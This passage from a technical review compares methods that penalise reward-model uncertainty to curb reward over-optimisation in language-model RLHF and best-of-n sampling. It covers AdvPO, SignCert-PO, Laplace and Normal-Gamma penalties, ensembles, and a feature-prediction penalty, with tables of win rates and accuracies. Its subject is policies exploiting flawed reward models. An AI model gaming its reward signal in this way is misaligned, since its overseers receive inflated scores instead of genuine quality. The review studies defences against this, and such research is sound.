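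| Separate leverage penalties against no uncertainty penalty | 33.5% | 27.0% | 50% | 30% |
| AdvPO against no uncertainty penalty | 31.0% | 20.0% | 75% | 18% |
| AdvPO against separate leverage penalties | 36.0% | 24.5% | 67% | 30% |
| AdvPO against no uncertainty penalty, but with reference answers | 35.5% | 25.0% | 55% | 39% |

The first row is the closest test of a Normal-Gamma penalty in reinforcement learning, because its penalty is based on the leverage of individual answers. That penalty helped on TL;DR, but its lead on HH is only slightly larger than the standard error of about 5.5 points.

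The last row suggests that the reference answers account for much of AdvPO's success on TL;DR. Once the ordinary method also uses them, AdvPO's lead there shrinks from 57 points to 16, with a standard error of nearly 10. Zhang, Ton and colleagues chose the ellipsoid's size by trying four values of b², rather than taking it from a posterior. They kept the value that stabilised the uncertainty during training and gave the highest reward on validation prompts.

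### Checking the direction of each update

Ono and colleagues are partly right to argue that one shared worst case cannot distinguish reliable answers from unreliable ones. AdvPO's correction does vary between answers, and in the example above it lowers the rewards of code answers and leaves those of prose answers unchanged. But the correction does not depend on whether the reward model has ranked a particular answer correctly against others for the same prompt.

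Sign-Certified Policy Optimization (SignCert-PO) focuses on that ranking. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of answers, and the advantage A of an answer is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes the answer more probable if A is positive and less probable if A is negative, so a sign error moves the policy in the wrong direction.

Let h be the answer's features and h̄ the group's average. If the head's weights change by δ, the advantage changes by δᵀ(h − h̄). The smallest change that can reverse the sign therefore has length

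Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, which gives the worst case over all heads within a distance ε of the trained one. With ε = 0.1 and a feature distance of 2, an advantage of 0.5 becomes 0.3 and one of −0.5 becomes −0.3. A lower confidence bound would lower both advantages, which pushes the policy away from unfamiliar answers, whereas SignCert-PO mostly reduces how much the policy learns from them.

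When Δ is less than ε, the factor is negative and the update reverses. In the same group, an advantage of 0.1 would become −0.1. Ono and colleagues set ε so that a chosen fraction of each batch falls below it. In one set of their experiments, the method reversed 40 per cent of the updates.

The distance ‖h − h̄‖ treats every direction in feature space alike, including directions that the preference data covered thoroughly. This is practical because SignCert-PO then needs only the reward model and the policy's answers, not the training data. An appendix describes a Bayesian version that uses the Laplace posterior with Hessian H and replaces the ball around the trained head with an ellipsoid. The distance becomes s, the posterior standard deviation of the advantage, introduced earlier as the width for centred features. The factor becomes 1 − ε/z, where z = |A|/s is the number of standard deviations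 between the advantage and zero.

The same change works with the Normal-Gamma layer, using (bₙ/aₙ)Λₙ⁻¹ in place of H⁻¹. In the two-feature example, suppose two answers are each half a unit from the group average, the first in the prose direction and the second in the code direction. Their posterior standard deviations are 0.025 and 0.125 respectively, so the Bayesian version would subtract five times as much from the second answer's advantage.

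### A retest of the penalties

Ono and colleagues compared these methods on summarisation (TL;DR) and general instructions (AlpacaFarm). The table shows how often a gold model preferred the trained policy's answers to human-written ones. "No uncertainty penalty" means ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The ensemble method subtracts a multiple of the variance across three smaller reward models, and behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO) regularises reward model training.

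| Method | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 15.7% | 27.3% | 25.2% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
| No uncertainty penalty | 21.0% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 89.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| Ensemble variance penalty | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.1% | 81.8% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 50.0% | 63.1% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
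| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 69.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

AdvPO helped most where ordinary training had failed. On TL;DR with Pythia 1B, it won 47.0 per cent of comparisons, against 21.0 per cent without an uncertainty penalty. With Qwen2.5 1.5B, ordinary training worked well, and AdvPO reduced the win rate from 66.9 to 58.1 per cent. That drop is several times the variation between random seeds, so a penalty can evidently remove real improvements along with false ones.

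SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of the six columns, and its largest gains also came where ordinary training did badly. These comparisons have some weaknesses. Ono and colleagues designed one of the competing methods, and several results for the others come from a single run. They also chose every method's settings by the gold model's win rate, which a developer would not have. The ensemble penalty left Pythia 1B worse than before training, but the ensemble's three members were smaller than the single reward model.

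The KL penalty was still necessary with SignCert-PO. At a KL coefficient of 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO. At 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO did better than ordinary training with the same coefficient. It helped most when the reward model had the least training data.

### Penalties in best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n is a gentler test because the reference policy writes every candidate. Yang and colleagues drew 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and selected among them with a 70-million-parameter reward model. They estimated the reward model's uncertainty with a Laplace approximation over the adapter weights and scored the selected answers with a 7-billion-parameter gold model.

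Without a penalty, the gold reward eventually fell as n grew. The standard-deviation and variance penalties both reduced over-optimisation considerably and performed about equally well, with perhaps a slight advantage for the variance penalty at low KL divergence. Their similar performance does not contradict the scaling argument, because best-of-n cannot push features far beyond what the reference policy produces. An ensemble beat the single model by a wide margin, and adding the Laplace penalty to the ensemble improved it further.

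Yu and colleagues measure unfamiliarity differently in a method they call caution. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then subtract a multiple of its squared prediction error from each score. They trained the network only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy when choosing from 512 answers.

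| Test set | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BBH-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty raised accuracy on all three sets. On the two harder ones, MATH-500 and BBH-Hard, the reward model was so unreliable that ignoring it and choosing the most typical answer worked better than subtracting a penalty from its score. The reward model alone, stopped at the right n, would also have beaten the combined score on these two sets, since its accuracy peaked at 11.5 per cent on MATH-500 and 17.3 per cent on BBH-Hard.

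Yu and colleagues normalised both scores and varied the weight on the penalty. On GSM8K, accuracy with 512 answers rose from 72.5 per cent at a weight of 0.2 to 80.2 per cent at 0.6, and only slightly further, to 81.0 per cent, at 0.8.

Some of the gain from the penalty may come from detecting answers in the wrong format rather than answers with uncertain rewards. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was wrong and ignored the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th. The prediction error is also not a calibrated measure of uncertainty. Larger networks reproduced the features more accurately, but penalties based on them gave a final accuracy of 78.4 to 80.2 per cent, compared with 81.3 to 82.2 per cent for smaller networks. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the larger networks also predicting the features of unfamiliar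 answers well, which made those answers harder to detect.
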